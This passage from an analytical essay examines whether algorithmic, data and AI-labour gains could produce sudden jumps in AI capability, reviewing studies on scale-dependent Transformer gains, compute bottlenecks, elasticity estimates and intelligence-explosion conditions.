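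Much of this follows from how researchers define A. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. A × C is then true by definition at the level where researchers measured A. It can be wrong only if they use the same A at other levels, which assumes that a method that saves nine tenths of the compute for a small model does the same for a huge one. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI affects the economy, relies on this assumption and lists it among its limitations.

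The best-known estimate of A for language models rests on the same assumption. In 2024, Ho and colleagues calculated from data on hundreds of past models that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. The estimate is very uncertain. Using updated data, Epoch AI puts the growth at 3 times a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64. The statistical model also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this error, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

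### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If a new method needs compute C/f(C) to do as well as an old one with compute C, then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain at that scale. Effective compute is a good measure only if f(C) is the same for every C.

They first ran ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time to find out what it contributes. Their test model was a Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models now use. It had only 3.6 million parameters. Each improvement saved less than half the compute:

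| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each block | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05 times |

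The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The comparison started from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Old parts may work worse in a new network than in the networks people designed around them, so putting an old part back into the new network would exaggerate what its replacement contributed. The exact gap is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a gain of 5.9 times.

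The 7.9-fold gain applies at a loss of 5.3. At a loss of 4.4, which takes far more compute to reach, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already 29-fold. To find the pattern, the researchers trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted the curve

L = 1.9 + K/C^a

to each type. The number 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, and K is a constant for each type of network. The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. To match a Transformer that uses compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Its disadvantage grows in proportion to C^0.39. If a laboratory has a hundred times as much compute, the change from LSTMs to Transformers is worth about six times as large a factor.

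An early Transformer without four of the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. The later improvements therefore roughly fit the idea of effective compute, but the original move to Transformers does not.

These runs don't give a value for σ, because "Transformer" is a design, not a quantity that could rise by one percent. But they do show that a stock of compute makes the proportional jump larger in this case, as it would for inputs with σ below 1. The fitted curves imply no ceiling on LSTM performance, however, so an LSTM with enough compute could match any Transformer, though it would need an ever larger multiple of the Transformer's compute.

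Sanderson and colleagues had already suggested in 2025 that the gains from large design changes depend on compute in this way. They estimated that the move to Transformers gave a gain of 20 to 50 times for training runs of about 10^19 operations. Ho and colleagues put the gain at 60 times, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at 77 times at 2017 compute levels, so the three estimates are fairly close for that period.

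### Extending the curves to 2023

The larger claims come from extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute assumed for 2023. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 comes to 3,360 times.

| Source of the gain | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
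| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The first two gains depend on scale. For someone training with 10^16 operations, all the progress together could amount to a factor of only about 20, which is less than the factor of about 32 by which Moore's law alone would have improved hardware over ten years. Large laboratories have therefore gained far more than small ones from the same published ideas.

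If this is right, Ho and colleagues attributed to a steady flow of new algorithms some progress that came from growing compute, which kept making one old invention more valuable. Multiplying A by C then counts some of that growth twice. The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the efficiency of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

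The study extrapolates nearly five orders of magnitude beyond its largest runs to reach the scale of 2023, so small errors in the exponents matter a great deal. When the researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the loss at 10^16 operations at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the study put the total at more than 20,000.

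The LSTM's exponent might also be too low because few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well. Similarly, researchers long thought that plain gradient descent trained Transformers much worse than newer methods did, until others found settings that left only a small difference. Earlier experiments disagree on whether network design changes the exponent. Some on other tasks found hardly any effect, while one on speech found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs. The evidence that Transformers scale better seems stronger than the evidence for how much better.

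### Better data counted as better algorithms

None of these experiments varied the training data, and better data also reduce the compute a model needs. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency across all stages of training improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and their designs hardly look different enough to explain such a large gain. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers used to train on rough collections of web pages, but now they filter the text, generate some of it with other models and tailor it to the tasks they care about.

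Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. With 10^19 operations per model, switching from the oldest to the newest text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest to the newest recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

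Patel and Han conclude that the gains from better training recipes and better data are mostly independent, because adding together a separate effect for each explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But their estimate of the combined gain is 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains gives about 44 times. Better recipes and better data therefore seem to be partial substitutes at this scale, though noisy test scores may explain part of the difference.

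The results may not carry over to the largest models. Patel and Han think that careful selection of text matters most for small models, which have little room for useless material. A large model can absorb almost everything, and strict filtering would force it to train on the same pages repeatedly. The gain from filtering would then shrink as compute grows, whereas the gain from the Transformer grows. A laboratory with many chips would get a smaller proportional jump from discovering filtering than a laboratory with few.

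Estimates of how much algorithms contributed to the same progress can differ widely. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing time, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting programs to the hardware and 8 from better data, though he did not check the split in detail. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithmic progress with a factor of 700, similar to the whole saving, but they measure the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss.

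Some apparent savings in training compute leave out the compute used to train another model. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 percent of the larger BERT's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, which had to be trained first. Counting only DistilBERT's training run therefore overstates the gain from better algorithms.

How quickly a missing input can arrive depends on which of these it is. A laboratory can apply a new filtering method within weeks to text it already owns. Text written by human experts arrives gradually, and every page costs money. If progress in data came mostly from such writing, a shortage of "algorithms" would be unlikely to end suddenly.

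### What a stock of chips adds

If an algorithm's gain grows with scale, discovering it later produces a larger jump in effective compute, provided that compute keeps growing in the meantime. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, switching from LSTMs to Transformers multiplied effective compute by about 77 in 2017. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2023, but laboratories had kept enlarging their LSTMs at the same pace, the switch would have multiplied it by about 1,300, roughly 17 times more than in 2017. The 2023 figure assumes a good balance between model size and text.

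The difference in loss is much smaller. With an exponent of 0.067, a 77-fold gain lowers the removable part of an LSTM's loss by about 25 percent, and a 1,300-fold gain lowers it by about 38 percent. The example also assumes that laboratories would have kept paying for ever larger LSTMs even if the results were disappointing.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that such a delay would be unlikely to last, because by 2026 even a badly built Transformer would have beaten an LSTM so clearly that somebody would have noticed. By this reasoning, growing compute makes the overlooked algorithm both more valuable and easier to find, which limits how far the overhang can grow, except where the algorithm shows no benefit in the tests people run.

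Mixture-of-experts designs, like transformers, may bring larger gains when more compute is used. The decomposition above puts their gain at a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20. Although the estimates differ, both studies suggest that a stock of compute makes this design more valuable.

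Some methods may bring almost no gain until compute passes a certain level. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there are no successes to reinforce. Epoch AI thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, even if somebody had thought of it. Nobody has measured how the gain from this kind of training changes with compute, so the case for strong complementarity here still rests mostly on how the method works.

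Other algorithms let laboratories use compute that would otherwise be useless. As models and the computers that train them grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. Patel and Han argue that much of the value of research on model design comes from removing such obstacles. Byrnes gives the example of long texts. The original Transformer could in principle process a text of any length, but beyond a modest length it needed so much memory that the chips were idle almost all the time. Until that problem was solved, more chips of the same kind would have helped very little.

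Experiments with a fixed amount of compute measure almost none of this benefit. A method that keeps a run stable on 100,000 chips may save no compute on eight, but it would be very valuable to a laboratory that owns 100,000 chips and cannot use them together.

### A new method that needs little compute

If future advances resemble the Transformer, a laboratory will need a lot of compute to benefit fully from them. The opposing view is that the most important advance will need very little compute, which would make the overhang larger. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects that language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, eventually will. His main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain, a single design simple enough for the genome to specify, which enabled people to invent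 farming, science and computers.

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such a system from scratch and run it at human speed. Even if each copy needed an H100, which is more hardware than Byrnes guesses, OpenAI could have run about 1.7 million copies on the hardware it had at the end of 2025, as soon as it had the algorithm. Its rivals could have done the same with their own chips. A small group could also build the first system with ordinary hardware, so a chip shortage would not slow the discovery, and others would have little warning.

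This is an overhang in the running sense. The number of copies is the number of chips divided by the number each copy needs, so chips and efficiency multiply each other and σ is 1. The proportional test doesn't help here, because the number of copies starts at zero and any increase is infinite in percentage terms. In absolute terms, the jump is proportional to the stock of chips, so twice as many chips means twice as many copies on the first day. The argument therefore doesn't require σ to be below 1.

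Byrnes's argument requires that language models cannot already do most of the new systems' work on those chips. If they can, the gain is only the difference between what the two can do. The better language models become before the discovery, the smaller the jump for a given stock of hardware. His expectation that language models will stop short of human-level intelligence therefore matters as much to his conclusion as his guess about the graphics card.

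The largest known gain in language model algorithms grew with compute and was modest at small scales, which seems to count against Byrnes's view. But he estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the Transformer, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than ten since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He infers that once researchers know what they are trying to do, they soon come close to the best way of doing it. If so, a new kind of algorithm would not remain an inefficient prototype for many years. If it needed little compute, researchers could also test changes much faster than they can with language models. Byrnes does not regard one case as strong evidence, and he allows that research on image recognition might suggest otherwise.

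Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a weaker, incomplete version of the new method would come first, that people would probably combine it with language models, and that its abilities would rise in visible steps. Byrnes grants that very profitable inventions rarely remain undiscovered for years after they become possible, though he cites wheels on suitcases as one exception.

Other critics asked why anyone should expect the discovery soon, given that neuroscientists have studied the brain for so long without finding its learning algorithm. One answer is that the necessary experiments have only recently become cheap. In 2025 about $200,000 would buy 3 × 10^23 operations, a rough estimate of what a human brain performs in a lifetime. If the algorithm needs that much compute, people have had little time to look for it, and the hardware that could run it has not sat unused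 for long. If it needs only a gaming graphics card, the price of compute hardly explains why nobody has found it yet.

Several designs proposed since the Transformer match it without clearly beating it. Some critics take this as a sign that most of the remaining gains will come from scale. Others reply that the limit may come from the approach these designs share, in which case their similar results don't show how well a different approach would do.

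### Old chess computers as a test

Chess is one of the few fields where people have run a much newer algorithm on old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates how strong Stockfish would be on a 1994 home computer. The result supports one part of Byrnes's argument, because it shows that better software can make an ordinary machine play very well. Two decades of work went into Stockfish, however, which fits less well with the idea of a sudden discovery by a small group.

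The measurement gives the gain at the old scale only. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches that would also show whether the gain changes with scale. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its own time, and the new program gets only as much computing power as it needs to win. In the second, the new program runs on today's hardware, and the old program gets as much computing power as it needs to keep up. If, to use made-up numbers, the new program needed 1 percent of the old hardware and the old program needed 10,000 times the new hardware, the gain would be 100-fold at the old scale and 10,000-fold at the new one. If both matches gave the same gain, effective compute would describe chess well.

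*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) shows why the second match is hard to carry out. Rebel 6, an old program, lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish overnight. A result like this cannot show how far behind the old program is, because Rebel 6 would have lost every game whether it needed a hundred times more computing power to match Stockfish or a million times more.

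Neural-network chess programs play weakly on slow hardware, which is some evidence that the gain in chess depends on scale. In that respect, they resemble the Transformer more than the low-compute algorithm that Byrnes expects.

Old machines may also have too little memory to run a new algorithm. *Measuring hardware overhang* points out that nobody could run a self-driving car on an Atari, however good the program. Today's AI chips have far more memory, but manufacturers designed them for the calculations that current neural networks need. An algorithm modelled on the brain might use them well or badly. If it used only a hundredth of their capacity, OpenAI would have 17,000 copies instead of 1.7 million until manufacturers had built more suitable chips.

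## Research labour and experimental compute

Finding better algorithms takes research labour and experimental compute, and AI systems are making the labour cheaper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort is growing by less than 5 percent a year, and that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. It expects the largest speed-ups in fields like mathematics, where researchers can make much progress by reasoning, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. Much of AI research is programming, but researchers usually find out whether a training method works by training a model with it.

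Suppose AI gives a laboratory 100 times as much research labour while its experimental compute stays the same. The table shows how research input, the combined effect of labour and compute, changes if the two have equal weights and start in balance.

| σ | Research input with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Further rise if compute also grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 times |
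| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 50.5 times |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 | 17 times |
| 1 | 10 | none | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 | none | 2.8 times |

At σ = 0.5, most of the new labour would go unused because experimental compute would be the scarce input. A laboratory could not put much of this labour to use by giving up its large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so moving all of that to experiments would have increased experimental compute by about a ninth. The laboratory might free more by taking chips away from paying customers, but otherwise it would have to wait for new chips.

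### When growth becomes explosive

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when cheap research labour would make algorithms improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips. Their growth equation is

dA/dt = constant × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. F is a CES function of research compute K and research labour L, with a weight of γ on compute. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a constant research input improves algorithms by the same percentage every year, and if φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks because ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for parallel projects duplicating each other's work.

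Whitfill and Wu then assume that somebody builds an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. With H human researchers, a stock K_inf of chips for running models, and a compute cost of c per copy, total labour is

L = H + A × K_inf/c.

Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, which find better algorithms. Whether this loop becomes explosive depends on σ.

| σ | Condition for explosive growth | Effect of ever more AI labour |
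|---|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 | Compute puts a ceiling on F |
| exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | F rises by 1 − γ percent for each percent of labour |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | F eventually rises as fast as labour |

As a hypothetical example, let φ be 0.5, λ 0.75 and γ two thirds. The sum is then 1.25 if σ is above 1, so growth is explosive, but only 0.75 if σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only when φ exceeds 1. If φ did exceed 1, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for explosive growth without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

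These conditions describe long-run growth, but the path there can matter more. With a σ of 0.9, an explosion in this sense requires φ to exceed 1. With equal weights, though, the ceiling is so high that a great deal of progress could come before the ceiling has much effect.

### Two estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, one per laboratory per year, although the years they list add up to 25. Assuming that laboratories minimise costs, they measured how strongly research compute per employee responded to wages relative to the price of compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

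They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. That number is

E = x × K/K_train,

where K_train is training compute and x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If a laboratory can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean fixed proportions.

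Both estimates come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, yet its share of spending grew, as one would expect if σ were above 1. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at the scale of the largest run costs ten times as much. When compute is counted in experiments of that size, its price rose relative to labour while its share of spending grew, which points to a σ below 1.

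The near-frontier estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute, and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. A wrong ratio does not affect the raw-compute estimate as long as the true ratio was constant. In the near-frontier estimate, however, a constant ratio means that E, one of the two inputs, never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and only headcount is left to determine σ. An estimate near zero therefore shows little more than that headcount, at a given level of training compute, hardly varied with the relative price of labour. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

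The ratio of research compute to final training compute is also in doubt. Whitfill and Wu assume that research takes a third as much compute as final training. But if final training took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, everything else took nine times as much as final training. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research, but the gap is so wide that it is hard to be confident the ratio was the same in 2014.

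The wage data also have gaps. Financial statements cover DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu filled in wages from job postings, salary websites and news reports, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. The raw-compute estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling at roughly 300 times the starting research input. With a standard error of 0.10, however, the estimate is also consistent with no ceiling.

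The data also come from years in which compute became more plentiful relative to researchers. Automation would move the ratio in the opposite direction, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and the CES function holds σ constant at those ratios only by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### The dispute over a compute limit

Because AI research has not produced a good estimate, both sides have used estimates from other industries. Forethought quotes an essay by Epoch AI that uses a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that at that value, a software-only acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

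Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, calculates that with equal weights such a σ would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed. The economic estimates of σ he knows of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times the present speed. He finds any ceiling below ten times implausible, because unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, improve every part of the software and test ideas on smaller models, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He concludes that σ in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

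These ceilings depend heavily on the assumption of equal weights. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of a laboratory's research spending. With that weight on compute, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 8 at σ = 0.83, and to below 3 at σ = 0.7. Someone who is sure that the ceiling is above ten can infer that σ is at least 0.85, but anyone less sure has more reason to expect a compute limit than Davidson's table suggests.

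Davidson also doubts that the manufacturing estimates apply. They mostly come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but automation could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher because firms reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, and AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. The estimates also cover the effect of having more workers, not better ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

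The most important disagreement is about which input is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. On this view, a software-only acceleration increases the number of experiments as well as the amount of research labour. But Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms raise effective compute for research and for training by the same factor. If only experiments near the size of the largest models count, the number a laboratory can run does not change.

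Davidson replies that this argument implies progress in algorithms should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments fell, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. Whitfill and Wu's data cannot test this, because their one-third assumption keeps the number of such experiments constant. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) provides some evidence against Davidson's view. It finds that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds generally, small experiments will miss many of the most valuable ideas.

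A laboratory might also discover how to learn more from small runs, which would raise x. A tenfold rise in x has the same effect on research input as ten times as many near-frontier experiments, and it needs no new chips. If σ is low and AI labour is already plentiful, such a discovery could sharply speed up research. A shortage of experiments could therefore end much faster than a shortage of chips.

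Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite compute bottlenecks. He thinks these bottlenecks would matter little early on, because any σ between 0.83 and 1 gives similar results until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. The CES function with equal weights supports this only in part. With a thousand times the labour, research input grows about 10-fold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it grows about 20-fold and 316-fold. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time.

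### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think existing data cannot resolve this dispute. They estimate the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. In the growth equation above, r is λ/(1 − φ), and if research input grows at the same rate as AI labour, an explosion requires r above 1. When they measure research input by the number of published papers, their central estimates of r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning are all above 1, with wide margins of error.

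For a second estimate, they used OpenAI's own staff and compute. With g for continuous growth rates per year, compute grew at 1.3, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Giving compute a weight of two thirds,

r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

Both inputs were growing in those years. If compute is fixed and σ is 1, only labour's third of the weight counts, so r has to be divided by three. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates then fall below 1. An earlier Forethought report also assumed a σ of 1 but considered the returns comfortably high enough for an explosion. People who agree about σ can therefore disagree about the outcome, because it also depends on the weight of compute.

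Both measures of research input miss work done elsewhere. For example, the residual connections in language models were heavily inspired by work on computer vision, and laboratories constantly borrow from academic research. Academic staff and computing budgets have probably grown more slowly than those of the big companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they could not tell whether progress has sped up recently.

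One proposed experiment would give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each discovers. Another would test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A study of how much software progress comes from better data would also help, since a shortage of data could hold back an acceleration even if compute did not. The main obstacle is cost, because testing whether a method works at the largest scale requires paying for a training run of that size.

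Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would have to be precise, because with equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises research input by 33 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 46 percent at σ = 2. Asking about ten or a hundred times as many researchers would distinguish these cases better, but managers have no experience of such increases.

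### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ and ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. A shortage of experimental compute, human judgement or data would reduce this response over time, so their calculation applies only to the moment of measurement. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in chips or staff. It requires that

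(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

They put the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On this scale the last factor is about 6.5, so the middle factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

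One estimate of the actual effect is about 9 percent for each point a model's score rises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with AI, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. The true effect is probably smaller, since the engineers may have overestimated their gain and labour is only one of the inputs to research.

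But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses for all stages of training together, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7 percent. Research inputs may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation gives little reason to think that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it doesn't show how far away one is.

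### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of research long before others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a training process that has two necessary steps, whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, so A is 0.5, and AI can improve only the second step. Raising A₂ to 10 lifts A to 0.91, a gain of 82 percent. Raising it to 100 lifts A to 0.99, which adds only 9 percent. However efficient the second step becomes, A stays below 1, because the first step is no more efficient than before.

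Apart from a constant factor, this is the CES function with σ = 1/2, so the spurt leaves an overhang. If A₂ has reached 100 and A₁ then rises to 100 as well, A jumps from 0.99 to 50. A new model that can suddenly do the neglected part of the research could release much of this overhang, although it would still need time and compute to find the improvements. A spurt can also end because little room for improvement remains, in which case it leaves no overhang. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

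Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its results cheaply, for instance in making finished models run faster, and least with new network designs. They describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each further 1 percent increase in speed, according to interviews with human contributors. The point at which the agents levelled off is uncertain because their results come from a single run.

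Algorithms as a whole could also advance faster than training compute. Cunningham and colleagues imagine an extreme case of algorithms that work only at large scale, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. AI researchers could then keep improving A beyond T without making models any more capable until larger training runs became possible. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that laboratories with a fixed supply of compute might get around this limit by looking for methods that work well in small runs. Laboratories may have found methods suited to large runs because they kept buying more compute.

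### More AI labour and more capable AI labour

Many forecasts, including one by the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, treat research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this makes the amount of labour a perfect substitute for its quality. On that assumption, enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

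Tadepalli divides research into many tasks that are complements, with σ below 1 between them. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, α. Efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks, so a higher efficiency means more AI labour from the same chips. With human labour L, research output can never exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

however much AI labour there is. The table applies the model with σ = 1/2 and measures output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone.

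| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with AI labour worth 10 times the staff | Output with AI labour worth 10,000 times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 99 |
| 99% | 11 | about 5,050 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, a laboratory with a thousand times as much AI labour as an otherwise identical one produces only about a tenth more. The extra labour is a large overhang. If a new model then raises the share of tasks AI can do to 90 percent, output rises about 25-fold in the laboratory with more AI labour and only threefold in the other. Raising the share to 99 percent increases the first laboratory's output another fiftyfold but hardly changes the second's, which is now limited by its small number of AI workers.

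A lasting acceleration on fixed chips therefore needs both capability and efficiency to rise fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both returns must exceed 1. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff, 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07. The return for capability is about 3.45, based mainly on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI models can complete half the time. That task length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. In the model, each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

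The capability estimate depends on how research work is distributed across long tasks, and Tadepalli fits that distribution to only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Using all the tasks longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4, still above 1. The efficiency estimate is less secure, because the four growth rates behind it range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of cases. The ranges reflect only how much published estimates differ, so the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion.

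By this calculation, knowing σ better would resolve only 2 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 45 percent for the rate of efficiency progress. But Tadepalli's σ describes how well AI labour can replace human labour across tasks. The baseline of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, and nobody has estimated the value for AI research directly. The model also treats better research taste (skill in choosing what to try) as just another gain in efficiency. The AI Futures Project gives a large role to superhuman taste, which could let researchers learn more from a limited number of experiments.

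The model leaves out experimental compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges. It describes how much research labour a laboratory could have, but the laboratory would still have to combine that labour with experiments. If σ between labour and experiments were 1/2, with equal weights and a fixed supply of experiments, even the 5,050-fold output in the table would not quite double research input.

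## From lower loss to a visible jump in ability

The jumps calculated earlier were in output, research input or effective compute. People outside a laboratory never see these, only whether a model finishes the task they gave it. The function g, which maps loss to ability, can turn a small gain in the inputs into a large jump in ability, or a large gain into a change few people notice.

Relabelling output y as g(y) changes the size of a jump but leaves the curves of equal output unchanged. The elasticity of substitution, σ, therefore stays the same too, so g can't be inferred from it. With the hundredfold stock from the earlier examples, equal weights and σ = 1/2, output rises from 1.98 to 100 when the scarce input arrives. The table shows this rise under several made-up choices of g.

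| Label | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output y | 1.98 | 100 | 50.5 times as much |
| Revenue, if it grows with √y | 1.4 | 10 | 7.1 times as much |
| Removable loss, if it equals y^(−0.1) | 0.93 | 0.63 | down by about a third |
| Score on an easy test, y/(y + 1) | 66% | 99% | up 33 points |
| Score on a hard test, y/(y + 50) | 4% | 67% | up 63 points |

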